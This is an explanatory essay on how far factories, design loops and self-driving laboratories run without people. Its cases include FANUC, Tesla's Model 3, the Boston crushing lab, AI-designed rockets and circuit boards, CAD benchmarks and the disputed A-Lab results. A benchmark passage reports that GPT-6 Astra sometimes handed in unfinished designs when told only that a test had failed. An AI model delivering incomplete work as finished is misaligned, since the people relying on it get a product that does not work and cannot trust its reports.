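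EFFRA, a European association for manufacturing research, gives a less flattering account in *Consumer goods sector*, which describes a research project on robotic handling that uses the plant as a test case. EFFRA calls the lines state of the art, fast and efficient, but says the measures that keep the process stable make it rigid. The order of steps cannot vary, the parts can differ only slightly in shape, and each line makes one to three very similar variants. Both accounts could be right if Philips spreads its models over many lines, or if the feeders adapt more easily than the stations after them. The project proposed automating the pop-up trimmer and the drive train next. Their parts vary widely in shape and assembly order, and some are awkward to grasp and place.

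Philips also used the method for only some of its razors. Standard models relied mostly on manual labour, according to SA Instrumentation & Control's *Future-proof assembly concept for high-end shavers* (2017), while demand for consistent quality in the expensive ones pushed the Drachten factory towards automation. A new fixture costs the same whether it is used for a thousand razors or ten million, so a product has to sell in large numbers, or at a high price, before a fully automatic line pays for itself.

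### Cables, screws and small stoppages

Fixtures work for rigid parts, but a cable has no fixed shape, and it changes shape when a robot pulls on one end. Locating the plug does not show where the rest of the cable lies or whether it is about to catch on something. NEDO, a Japanese state agency that funds industrial technology, backed a project to make robots assemble factory equipment that contains cables, which it said had been difficult until then. The researchers had to combine three-dimensional sensing of the cables and the surrounding rigid parts with control of the force the robot applied. They also needed the robot to recover automatically from its mistakes.

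Yazaki, which makes wiring and other equipment for cars, still depends heavily on manual labour for such parts, according to News On Japan's *Yazaki Opens Physical AI Research Hub*. The company is experimenting with robots that choose how to pick things up, and it records the arm muscle activity of skilled workers to preserve their techniques. But the head of its innovation centre said it was not aiming, "at least at this stage", for a factory where AI completely replaces people.

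Cables also cause trouble inside the robots themselves. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* describes a factory that makes metal cabinets for robot controllers. It opened in 2000 as the company's first attempt at full automation, with robots cutting, bending, welding and painting the sheet metal. Minor stoppages and inefficient handling of parts held it back. For a second building in 2011, engineers rearranged the equipment, added buffers so that machines waited less for each other, fitted the robots with cameras and used a new type of arm to reduce cable problems. A third building followed in 2016, with more checks on bends and welds. From 2022 the company re-equipped the first building with machines that clean the dies automatically and wireless devices that remove the need for more of the cables.

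After more than two decades, FANUC's stated goal for that building was to run for long hours "with minimal staff", rather than with none. Cabinet production was automatic, but improving the factory still depended on engineers, who studied the stoppages, found the bottlenecks and designed the next building.

Yaskawa, another Japanese robot maker, brought a new factory into full operation in July 2026. AI-equipped robots there assemble other AI-equipped robots and can plan their own actions from broad instructions. Small failures matter in tasks such as fastening screws. According to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026), letting the robots retry on their own raised the reported success rate for this task from 99% to more than 99.9%.

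For a robot arm with 50 screws, this improvement would raise the share assembled without a failed screw from about 61% to about 95%, if failures are independent. If failures were purely random, a second attempt would also succeed 99% of the time, and the overall rate would reach 99.99%. If the true figure is close to 99.9%, about one failure in ten survives the retry, perhaps because the thread is damaged or the hole is out of line, which further retries would not fix. A person has to step in unless the robot can identify the fault and replace the part.

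### Ten million phones in Beijing

Phones are harder to make by the same method because their parts are tiny, many of them include flexible ribbon connectors, and the models change about once a year. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a plant in the Changping district of Beijing in 2024 to make its high-end phones, including folding ones. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said the plant runs around the clock without lights and can make about ten million phones a year. The company claims that it has automated all the key steps and that its own software can spot and correct production problems.

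These are the company's claims about its own plant. The term "key steps" leaves out the steps that Xiaomi does not consider key, as well as the people who bring in materials, repair the machines and prepare the line for another model. The capacity of ten million phones a year doesn't show how often people have to intervene, since the plant might need help once an hour or once a month and still reach it. Versions of the story on social media go further than the company and claim that the plant makes a phone every second, or more than 31 million a year.

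Xiaomi probably has one of the most automated phone plants in the world. But the plant relies on other companies for chips, screens and batteries, so even if it ran with no workers, it would automate only the last part of making a phone.

### Tesla takes the robots out

Carmakers have long used robots to weld and paint car bodies, but people still do most of the final assembly, when the wiring, seats and trim go in. When Tesla began producing the Model 3 in July 2017, it tried to automate much more of this work at its factory in Fremont, California, as well as the movement of parts to the line. It also built highly automated lines for battery modules in Nevada. Tesla had planned to make 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of 2017, but it made 2,425 in total in the last three months of the year.

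Several things went wrong. In November 2017 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that a contractor had failed to deliver a working section of the battery line, and that Tesla had to rewrite the software. In April 2018 he told CBS News that a complicated network of conveyors, meant to bring parts to the right places at Fremont, had not worked and that Tesla had ripped it out. He later described a robot that was meant to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack but kept failing to pick up the fluffy material.

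In April 2018, Musk admitted on Twitter that excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake, and specifically his own, adding, "Humans are underrated." The company replaced some automatic steps with manual or partly automatic ones. In June it put up another assembly line in a large tent outside the factory, with far less automation and many more people. Tesla finally built just over 5,000 Model 3s in the last week of that month, about a fifth of them in the tent.

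Today's robots would probably handle the mats better than those in Tesla's original plan. Tsukuba's robots can pick parts from a jumbled bin, and Yaskawa's use 3D sensors to open bags without damaging the contents. But the car did not need the mats, so removing them was a cheaper and better solution than improving the robots' grip. Tesla recorded the noise inside cars with and without the mats, could not tell the difference, and stopped fitting them.

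The conveyors' problems had more to do with layout and coordination than with sight or touch. Driverless carts like those at Tsukuba might have made the system easier to change, though someone would still have had to decide where and when thousands of parts should go. AI systems that write code might also have shortened the repair of the battery line's software, but they would still have needed time on the real machines to test the fixes.

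The car's design also made automation difficult. It had many separate panels for robots to place and align, and a long wiring harness, which is the sort of part robots handle worst. Tesla later replaced about 70 pieces in the rear underbody of its next car, the Model Y, with one or two large castings. With fewer parts, the body was easier for machines to build. An AI system that designed products for automatic factories could make choices like this from the start. That seems more promising than waiting for a robot that can do everything a person can.

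Tesla's schedule was also a cause, and would have remained one even with better vision and a better car. The company was introducing a new model, new equipment and new software at the same time, so a stoppage could come from any of them. FANUC, by contrast, had made cabinets for over a decade before it applied the lessons of its first building to its second. Analysts at Bernstein warned in early 2018 that robots could tighten bolts consistently but did not detect a crooked thread or a badly fitting part as people do. Such faults are common when a process is new, and the people who work around them also find out what is causing them.

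The robot industry had more modest hopes for final assembly at the time. Yoshiharu Inaba, the head of FANUC, suggested in an article by Fritz, Seiwert and Reimann that robots could replace half the workers there in the medium term. In the company's demonstration, a collaborative robot put the spare wheel in the boot, which spared the worker the lifting, but the worker still had to tighten it.

Newer robots can do more, but they are still a small part of the market. FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI Through Collaboration with Google* (2026) announced that FANUC had shipped more than 1,000 robots for AI-related applications in about five months after a trade show in December 2025. If the company was still making about 8,000 robots a month, that would be between 2% and 3% of its output. The shipment figure also doesn't show how many of these robots run without human help.

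### How common lights-out factories are

Very few factories that make discrete products, such as cars, appliances or furniture, run with no one on the floor, according to de Boer, an expert quoted in Assembly Magazine's *Lights-Out Automation*. The approach works better in some process industries, including food, medicines and microchips, where human contact can contaminate the product. TWI also finds relatively few real cases. Claims that such factories are spreading everywhere usually rest on the handful of plants above. Siemens sells software for these factories, but its *Lights-out factory* recommends a "lights-sparse" alternative for complicated or highly varied products, with unstaffed operation only in certain areas.

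The IFR's statistics show the growth of automation, but they count robots, not empty factories. Kodaira (2024), in *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots*, put worldwide shipments at about half a million a year. The IFR counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China, and about 4.7 million in operation. It also publishes robot density, the number of robots for every 10,000 people employed in manufacturing:

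| Country or region | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2023 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,012 |
| China | 470 |
| Germany | 429 |
| Japan | 419 |
| United States | 295 |
| World average | 162 |

Even South Korea, which had the highest robot density in the world, had about ten manufacturing employees for every robot. The world average was about 62. National averages could include a few factories with no staff, and robot density doesn't distinguish a robot that works alone all night from one that needs a worker beside it. But if unstaffed factories made a large share of the world's goods, it would be hard to explain why manufacturing employees outnumber robots by so much.

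De Boer says such factories are rare partly for economic reasons. People can improvise when something does not fit, and most assembly work offers no business case for replacing them completely. That could change if wages rose or robots became better at recovering from faults. For now, Drachten fits Timothy B. Lee's expectation that companies will leave the last few per cent of a job to people. The plant had about a tenth of Zhuhai's workforce, so Philips had already made most of the saving.

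## Machines that design, build and test other machines

FANUC's cabinet factory ran largely by itself, but its engineers had to work out each improvement. Two laboratory systems have nearly closed the loop between testing and redesign, one with small crawling robots and the other with plastic shells, but neither makes anything people would buy. AI has also designed useful hardware, including a working computer and several rocket engines, though people still carried the work from one step to the next.

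### Robots built from cubes

In 2000, Lipson and Pollack used a program to evolve designs for simple robots. A 3D printer made the bodies, but people had to assemble them and add the motors, according to *Toward Growing Robots*, a history of the field. In *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development* (2015), Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida used a robot arm, which they called the mother robot, to do the assembly.

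The arm worked with two kinds of cube. The larger, 6 cm across, contained a battery, a radio link and a motor that swung one face back and forth. The smaller was a plain wooden block. A computer program stored each robot as a list of one to five building steps. Each step specified how to turn the structure built so far, which cube to add and where to glue it. For a motor cube, it also set how far the motor should swing and at what point in the cycle. Every new design therefore included its own production plan, so nobody had to work one out afterwards.

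Before the arm built anything, the program rejected designs that were too heavy, would topple during construction, or had a motor that would strike another cube. When it made random changes to three-step designs, 55% of the results failed these checks. The arm then took cubes from a storage grid, joined them with hot glue and carried the robot to a test area. A radio signal started the motors, and the robot was scored on its speed, which was measured by an overhead camera over four or eight seconds.

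The search resembled selective breeding. After testing ten robots, the program kept the fastest unchanged and replaced the others with altered copies, or with robots that combined the first steps of one design with the last steps of another. Faster robots were more likely to be copied or combined. The program did not need a theory of how a cube slides over carpet, because the test measured each robot's speed directly.

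In five runs of ten generations each, the system tested 500 robots. About 96% of the builds succeeded, and failed builds scored zero. The fastest robots improved in every run:

| Floor | What was different about the run | Speed of the best three, first generation (cm/s) | Speed of the best three, tenth generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Five tests of each robot | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Carpet | Three builds of each robot | 1.3 | 2.9 |
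| Carpet | Fixed motor settings | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | Adjustable motor settings | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft foam | Good designs to start from, and human help with building | 5.0 | 7.2 |

The robots' speed doubled even though their motor settings were fixed and only their bodies could change. The measurements were noisy, and even the best robots' speeds varied considerably between generations, but a gain of more than 40% in all five runs is hard to attribute to chance.

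After each test, people pulled the robot apart and cleaned the glue off the cubes. In the last run, they also steadied robots that would have tipped over while the arm was building them, and looked for motors that might hit something. The researchers had switched off the program's checks for these two faults to allow more varied shapes. That run produced the most varied and fastest robots, although its good starting designs must have helped.

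Human help was useful because the arm's gripper could hold only 550 g, or at most three motor cubes, and the arm could add a new cube only to the top of the structure. In the runs without human help, one body shape became dominant after several generations. Brodbeck and colleagues also sampled 1.25 million random designs on a computer. Dropping the requirement for balance raised the effective number of distinct shapes from 8.9 to 23.2, and dropping every limit raised it to 35.6. A loop can find only designs that its machines can build, so less capable machines also narrow the search.

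The arm also relied entirely on cubes that people had made. This resembles the first phase of the NASA team's test plan, in which a robot assembles supplied parts, except that the arm built machines much simpler than itself.

### Crushing shells in Boston

A self-driving laboratory at Boston University crushes its products, so it does not have to take them apart. Software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine the next ones, as in similar systems in chemistry and biology. Five 3D printers stand in an arc around a robot arm, which can also reach a scale and a press that records force as it closes.

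Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, first used the system on a "crossed barrel", two discs held apart by slanting hollow columns. Four numbers define the shape: the number of columns, their thickness, the thickness of their walls and how far they twist. Much as with a car's crumple zone, the aim was toughness, the energy the object absorbs before it fails, without exceeding a limit on force.

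The team began with a grid search, printing three copies each of 600 designs spaced across the possibilities. It then let the software choose, using a method called Bayesian optimisation. After each test, a statistical model predicts the toughness of every untested design and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then picks the next design. One such rule, expected improvement, calculates

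EI(*x*) = the average of max(0, *U*(*x*) − *U*\*),

where *U*(*x*) is the unknown toughness of design *x* and *U*\* is the best result so far.

Suppose the best result is 41 joules. The model predicts 40 joules, give or take 1, for one new design and 38, give or take 6, for another. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement is about 0.08 joules for the first and 1.2 for the second. The rule picks the second, even though its predicted toughness is lower, because it has a much better chance of being far tougher than expected.

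In five of six campaigns, 100 tests chosen by software led to a tougher design than the one predicted from all 1,800 grid tests. In another campaign, which used several printers at once, the system matched the grid's result after 12 hours and 32 tests. This is apparently the basis for the team's claim of an almost 60-fold saving. The comparison slightly overstates the software's advantage, because two-thirds of the grid tests were on repeat copies.

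Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, gave the laboratory a harder problem. Their shapes were tubes whose height, width, wall thickness, cross-section and twist could all vary, with 11 numbers in total and seven plastics to choose from. They wanted a shell that would protect something fragile by absorbing as much energy as possible before the stress on it passed a threshold. If *σ* is the stress, *σ*ₜ the threshold and *ε* the fraction by which the press has flattened the shell, the efficiency is

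*K* = (1/*σ*ₜ) ∫ *σ* d*ε*,

counted up to the point where the stress first exceeds the threshold. A perfect shell would push back at exactly the threshold from first contact until it was completely flat, and would score 100%. Real shells buckle and weaken, or pack down too early and become stiff.

In each loop, software picked a design and a plastic for whichever printer was free, generated the printer's instructions and started the print. The arm collected the finished shell, weighed it and placed it in the press, which crushed it. The software then read the force curve and updated its model. The system ran about 50 tests a day and carried out 25,387 experiments in total, of which 13,250 gave valid data.

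The best previous score was 71.8%, for balsa wood, and the best synthetic material, a plastic foam, had reached 68.1%. The laboratory's best shell scored 75.2%, but this was partly luck, since repeat copies averaged 73.1%. Another design averaged 73.3% over 15 copies, so both designs seem to beat balsa.

The study's title refers to a partnership, and the researchers did contribute to the results. At first, the software tried to maximise efficiency at one fixed threshold. The researchers saw that a shell could score badly for several reasons, so they gave the software each shell's best efficiency and the threshold at which it occurred. The record rose from 45% to 55%. Much later, they noticed that many shells had the right weight but the wrong height. The printers were warming their beds to loosen the finished parts, and the arm was bending the soft plastic as it pulled them off. After the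 team let the parts cool first, the record rose from 60% to 68%. Finally, they found that the model was underrating the best designs, so they had it learn only from results close to the current best. The record then rose from 70.6% to 75.2%.

The researchers did not run a second campaign without these changes, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement the changes caused. They also added materials and new kinds of twist, changed the rule for choosing tests, steered the search towards lighter shells and confirmed by eye which prints had failed. But the three big corrections were all changes to software or settings, so current AI agents that write code and read data might be able to make them, although nobody has shown this on the Boston system. Someone would still have to change the reels of plastic and repair the printers.

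### A robot, a computer and a rocket engine

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Language and Physics*, used OpenAI's model GPT-5 to design continuum robots, which bend along their length like tentacles when motors pull on internal cords. When they asked GPT-5 for a complete robot, almost none of its designs worked even as simulation files. They therefore built a loop in which a program loaded each design into a simulator, moved its motors and reported faults such as self-collisions. A second copy of GPT-5 judged whether the design suited the task, and the first copy then revised it, up to eight times.

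A design took about nine minutes and cost $0.73. Across 14 tasks, 96% of the designs were physically plausible, and about 27% could do their task after a standard course of trial-and-error training in the simulator. Nearly 79% of the robots designed to press a button succeeded, compared with 6.7% of those designed to open drawers and none of those designed to brush a wall with controlled force. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and later models would probably do better.

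The researchers then picked three high-performing grippers, reconstructed them from the design files, printed and assembled the parts, and tested the grippers on real objects. All three worked, and their movements looked much like those in the simulation. But the researchers had chosen tasks in which the robot had a large base with room for motors, which made it easier to build. GPT-5 received reports on whether its designs were plausible, but not on how well they performed their tasks, so neither the simulated training nor the physical tests led to a better gripper.

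Quilter, a start-up in Los Angeles, used AI to lay out a more complicated product, a two-board computer with 843 parts. The computer started the Linux operating system on the first attempt. VentureBeat reports that the project took 38.5 hours of human labour, compared with the 428 hours that professional designers quoted. According to the trade publication PCD&F, the first version of a board rarely works, and companies often plan for three to five revisions.

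The software placed the components and routed the copper tracks between them. An engineer still defined the circuit diagram, the requirements and the constraints, according to SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer*. The AI may also have started from a circuit that already worked. In a Hacker News discussion posted by whynotmaybe, *Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI boots on first attempt*, a reader quotes Quilter as saying that it based the boards on a chipmaker's evaluation platform and that a staff engineer prepared the design, though this evidence is second-hand.

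Quilter says that 98% of placement, routing and physical checks was automated. People's hours fell by 91%, an 11-fold saving rather than the 50-fold saving that 98% might suggest, because preparing the job and correcting the result also take time. For the baseboard, the larger of the two quoted jobs, an engineer spent 12 hours cleaning up the layout instead of the quoted 238, according to All About Circuits. All of these figures come from the company, and no outsider appears to have checked them. They cover only the layout, which supplies the instructions for the separate jobs of manufacturing the boards and mounting the parts.

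3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, claims to have gone from specifications to firing two engines in less than three weeks, with no direct human input into the design. Each engine burned methane and liquid oxygen and produced about two tonnes of thrust. One had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle. The other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows around a central spike, keeping the engine efficient from sea level to space.

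The company's system, Noyron, calculates a design from physics, engineering rules and manufacturing limits written into its code. People therefore supplied much of the engineering in advance, even if nobody shaped these two engines directly. They also made the corrections. TCT Magazine reports that pressures and temperatures were within the expected ranges, but that starting and stopping the engines needed work, especially the aerospike, and that LEAP 71 decided to fit a more advanced ignition system.

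There is some outside evidence that Noyron's engines work. AEL's *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024), a short notice from a British test site, confirms that an earlier engine completed a long burn there at a quarter of the later engines' thrust. The notice does not verify the claim about who designed that engine, and the three-week figure for the later engines comes only from the company.

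Other companies' equipment builds the machines that Noyron designs, although LEAP 71 repeats a description of Noyron as "the first AI that builds machines". Aspire Space (2026), a LEAP 71 customer, announced in March that a 3D-printing company in Shanghai had made a Noyron-designed aerospike with ten times the thrust of the 20 kN engines. Its first firing was due later in 2026.

### How often the designs work

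These are cases that a company or research team chose to show. Benchmarks give a better idea of the failure rate. *Can It Actually Work?* introduces one called FunCADBench, in which AI models design 46 kinds of mechanism, from clamps and winches to alarm clocks and coin sorters. Each request describes what the mechanism should do, and the model decides how to achieve it. One agent designs the parts, another sets up tests for that particular design, and a simulator runs them. The first agent then revises its design without human help.

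The amount of information that came back from the tests made a large difference:

| What the designing model received | Successes by GPT-6 Astra (of 46) | Successes by Grok 4.6 (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full tests, with pass or fail as the only result | 0 | 8 |
| Full tests, with measurements and causes of failure | 22 | 19 |

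GPT-6 Astra scored zero partly because it sometimes delivered unfinished work when told only that a test had failed. The general pattern matches the Boston work, where the shells improved once the software received two measurements per test instead of one. Pictures mattered much less, since GPT-6 Astra still completed 20 of the mechanisms without seeing its designs.

A simulator alone was often not enough because the models tested the wrong things. GPT-6 Astra ran the timekeeping part of an alarm clock for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never checked the full sequence of setting the alarm, letting it ring and stopping it, and the finished clock had a wheel that cut through the alarm lever. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the best of the four models in the main comparison, designed a gripper that held an object once, but the object tipped over on release and the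 next grasp missed it. The formal tests revealed the fault, and the model widened the pads and reduced the squeezing force until both grasps worked.

Fable solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks. All four models did worst on mechanisms that depended on contact, such as latching, sliding, gripping or letting go. More attempts helped, and Grok solved 36 of the 46 tasks when it had up to eight tries and a record of the earlier ones.

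The parts can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) asked eight models for 300 parts each. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid shape, and 58% of those broke at least one engineering or manufacturing requirement. The models were much better at editing an existing part than at creating one. *CADEngBench* tested older models, including GPT-5.2, and allowed only one attempt, so current agents that can check and repair their work should do better. *BenchCAD* (2026) similarly found that models often recognised the type of part but got local details wrong.

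Some of these mistakes have a simple remedy. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) lists wrong units, arithmetic mistakes and formulas used outside their valid range among the typical errors of unsupervised agents. In its library, the language model chooses which tool to use, ordinary software does the calculations, and the important numbers are tied to explicit checks. Such checks would not have helped with the alarm clock, because no formula was wrong there.

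### From a drawing to a part

Even a correct drawing omits much of the information a factory needs, including the path the tool should follow. The Boston researchers chose shapes that a printer can form in one continuous line, so ordinary software could convert every design into a tool path. In *Foams with 3D Spatially Programmed Mechanics Enabled by Autonomous Active Learning*, for which researchers reused the laboratory's testing system, a script wrote the printer's movements for each foam, but partway through the researchers changed the property that guided the search. Milled parts need more complicated planning, which the MillBill system tries to automate.

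Fixtures are the next difficulty. A printed shell needs none because it sticks to the printer's bed, but the mother robot needed them for its cubes. After each turn, the arm set a motor cube down in a cardboard frame with a springy foil edge, which pushed the cube back to the centre so that small errors did not add up. The arm built on foam rubber covered with masking tape, sticky side up. These fixtures cost almost nothing, but a person had to foresee the problem and make the frame.

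A drawing also gives exact dimensions, but every manufacturing process varies, so tolerances state how much variation is acceptable. Gongora and colleagues printed the same crossed barrel 240 times and found a standard deviation of 4.6% in its mass and 12.8% in its toughness. A small error in the amount of plastic can therefore become a much larger error in performance. CADEngBench includes some basic manufacturing limits, such as walls at least 1 mm thick and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. Singh and colleagues describe these as general screens rather than proof that a factory can make the part. For the magnesium stent, Starostina and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra tighter limits, including a minimum inner diameter after the metal springs back, but people who knew the product had to write them.

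A design that works well in one material can perform worse in another. The best Boston shape for polylactic acid, a hard plastic, averaged 73.3% efficiency, while the best for one rubbery plastic reached 53%. The shapes did not keep their performance when swapped between the two classes of material. The efficiency score also doesn't measure what happens after the first blow, so the software could not use it to account for recovery. A minute after crushing, the rubbery shells had regained about 99% of their height, while the hard ones stayed at about 23%. The lower-scoring shell might therefore be the better product for a helmet liner that has to survive several knocks.

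Simulations also differ from reality. Some of Chen's robots did well in the simulator but could not be built, because their cords passed straight through their bodies and their motors were more powerful for their size than almost any that exist. The FunCADBench simulator can represent gears as a fixed relation between two shafts without modelling the contact between teeth, which saves time but leaves out friction and wear. Huang's robot joint jumped lower than its model had predicted, and the transmission was one suspected cause.

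The simulators are least accurate where parts touch, which is also where the AI models are weakest. *Can It Actually Work?* suggests measuring prototypes to correct the simulator, then testing each design over a plausible range of friction and manufacturing errors. The researchers printed and assembled some of the mechanisms as examples, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-powered timer, but the benchmark's scores all come from simulation.

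Physical testing avoids the gap, so both closed loops used it. *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* argues that simulation cannot predict every aspect of mechanical performance. The walls of the Boston shells buckle, fold and press against each other in ways that Snapp and colleagues could not calculate quickly or accurately enough. The printer also left small ridges in the walls that were not in the digital design. Because the software learned from real shells, it optimised the shells with the ridges included. However, the same shape might perform differently if another process made it.

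### Why the closed loops make simple things

The Boston shells suit a closed loop unusually well. One machine makes each shell from one material, with no assembly. The press closes at 2 mm a minute, so it can flatten a shell 2 cm tall in about ten minutes. The important result is a single number, and a failed design wastes only a little plastic.

Few useful products are like this. Huang's robot joint combined several materials and parts from different machines. A jump test takes seconds, but finding out whether the gears last could take months. Testing a rocket engine requires a test stand and liquid oxygen, and a bad design may destroy both the engine and the stand, so firing 25,000 engines to find a good one is impractical.

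Better search methods reduce the number of physical trials, as they did for the crossed barrel, and simulation could replace most of those that remain. Brodbeck and colleagues suggest using simulation to pick promising candidates for physical tests. This would work well for products whose simulations rank designs correctly, even if the exact numbers are wrong, but badly for a latch or a gripper, at least until models of contact improve.

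Designers can also change the product until machines can make it, as Tesla did with its large castings. LEAP 71 printed an earlier aerospike engine in copper as a single piece, with fewer joints that could leak and fewer fasteners to fit. Fraunhofer ILT, a German research institute involved in the project, counts this among the design's main advantages. A team from the University of Sheffield still had to prepare the engine for firing and help run the test.

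## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

Chemistry and biology laboratories can repeat the cycle of design, making and testing thousands of times because their tests can be quick and inexpensive compared with testing a rocket engine. Testing a chemical mixture may take only a drop of liquid and a light sensor. Most of these laboratories produce materials and recipes rather than machines, but an industry without people would also need a way to work out how to make its alloys, plastics and battery powders.

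*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a self-driving laboratory. A model uses the results of earlier experiments to propose the next ones. It may be a statistical model, like the one that chose the Boston shells, or a language model. Software turns the proposal into robot instructions, such as which bottles to draw from, how much to dispense and how long to heat the mixture. Robots carry out the instructions, and instruments record what happens, often as a curve. An analysis program converts these data into a result, such as the amount of protein in a sample, which the model uses in its next proposal.

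Language models reduce the need for specialised software in such a laboratory, but they also make reliability more important. An error that would only be a nuisance in text can become a wrong command to a robot, which can break equipment, waste scarce materials or injure someone.

Choosing experiments and running for long periods without help are also separate abilities. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the term "dark laboratory" for a laboratory that can keep running and handle its own faults, much like a lights-out factory. The paper describes robust recovery from faults as still immature.

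### Baking powders in Berkeley

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them in a furnace. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 57 compounds to make. To choose them, they searched the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable but were missing from the main database of known crystals. They excluded toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, and anything likely to react with air, which left 146 candidates. From these they picked the 57 whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

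Software wrote up to five recipes for each target, using 33,343 procedures extracted from published papers. Szymanski and colleagues give the example of a magnesium nickel phosphate. The first recipe used the most common source of each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the next, the software searched for a similar compound that chemists had made from other ingredients. It found a barium magnesium phosphate and replaced the barium carbonate in that recipe with nickel oxide. A second model predicted the best temperature for each recipe, and the laboratory used the average, 900°C, so that all five could share a furnace.

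Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol and pipetted the slurry into small ceramic crucibles. After drying, the samples spent four hours at the chosen temperature. Another robot arm ground them up, spread the powder on a holder and put it in an X-ray machine. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so a neural network compared the measured pattern of peaks with simulated ones to identify the compounds present. A second program then estimated how much of each compound the sample contained by adjusting a calculated pattern until it fitted the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.

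If the target made up half the sample or less, another algorithm planned new recipes. It worked from the assumption that solids usually react two at a time, and it recorded each reaction it found. For a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first recipes all stopped at the same two intermediate compounds. Calculations showed that turning those into the target would release only 8 millielectronvolts per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The algorithm then found a recipe with different ingredients that formed another intermediate, from which the last step would release 77 millielectronvolts per atom. This recipe yielded a sample that was 75% target.

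The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days. It made 36 of its 57 targets by the team's current count, although the original paper reported 41 of 58. Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36, and the part of the system that learned from failed experiments produced the other six. Eleven of the remaining targets formed too slowly. A chemist would usually grind such a sample again, or heat it for longer or at a higher temperature, but the algorithm did not have those options. The researchers obtained two more compounds when they tried these steps by hand.

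### Thirty-six successes and an old yellow pigment

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, examined all the claimed products and concluded that none of them was new. They were impressed by the robots and the choice of recipes, and mostly criticised the last step, the analysis of the X-ray patterns. They found faults in 35 of the 36 products that the original paper had classed as full successes (not the same 36 as in the current count), and many had more than one.

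| Fault that Leeman and colleagues found | Products affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common error comes from how the Materials Project represents crystals, with each element in its own fixed positions. In real crystals, two metals often share the same positions at random, and the disordered version may be a compound that chemists already know. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄, for example, would produce an X-ray peak at about 21 degrees that the disordered form lacks. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak, so it was probably the disordered form, a mixed crystal of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years.

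X-rays could hardly have settled the question for some products, because tin, indium and antimony atoms scatter them almost equally and the pattern barely changes when these elements swap places. Five of the products were lead-antimony oxides of this general kind, which Leeman and colleagues identified as relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that had needed the new recipe, was the only one that none of the four criticisms applied to. But in 2023, after the A-Lab team first submitted its paper, mineralogists described crocobelonite, a natural mineral with the same composition.

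Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided more data to support the claimed products but accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. He wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

Szymanski and colleagues later published an *Author Correction* (2026) in Nature, explaining that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They dropped another compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They also changed the paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, replacing "novel" with "inorganic".

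The correction removes the claim that mattered most to the critics. It also narrows the dispute over the chemistry by counting a partly disordered version of a target as a success. By that definition, the A-Lab made most of the materials it attempted, but it had no reliable way to determine whether any of them was a discovery.

### What a wrong measurement does to a loop

Measurement errors do more damage in a closed loop than in a single experiment, because the software uses the measurements to decide what to do next. The A-Lab stopped working on a compound once the analysis indicated that the target made up more than half of the sample. Wrongly identifying the target would therefore end the search with a false success, while missing a target that was there would make the robots waste days on further recipes.

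An error could also spread from one compound to another. The A-Lab kept its record of reactions for the whole campaign and used it to skip experiments whose outcomes it inferred from earlier ones, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%. If an intermediate in that record was misidentified, the lab could skip a good recipe without ever testing it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* similarly warns that one false observation can distort later decisions, and recommends keeping a traceable history of every sample, calibration and failure. Faster robots or a better search method would not correct such errors, and might only produce wrong answers more quickly.

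The Boston laboratory had an easier job, because a press measures force directly. An X-ray pattern has to be interpreted, and several mixtures may explain it. Leeman and colleagues argue that looking for evidence of the intended compound is therefore not enough. The analysis should also test whether known compounds could explain the pattern, and prefer them if they can. Software could do this, and a second instrument that identifies the elements present would rule out some mistakes. The A-Lab team itself suggested adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry.

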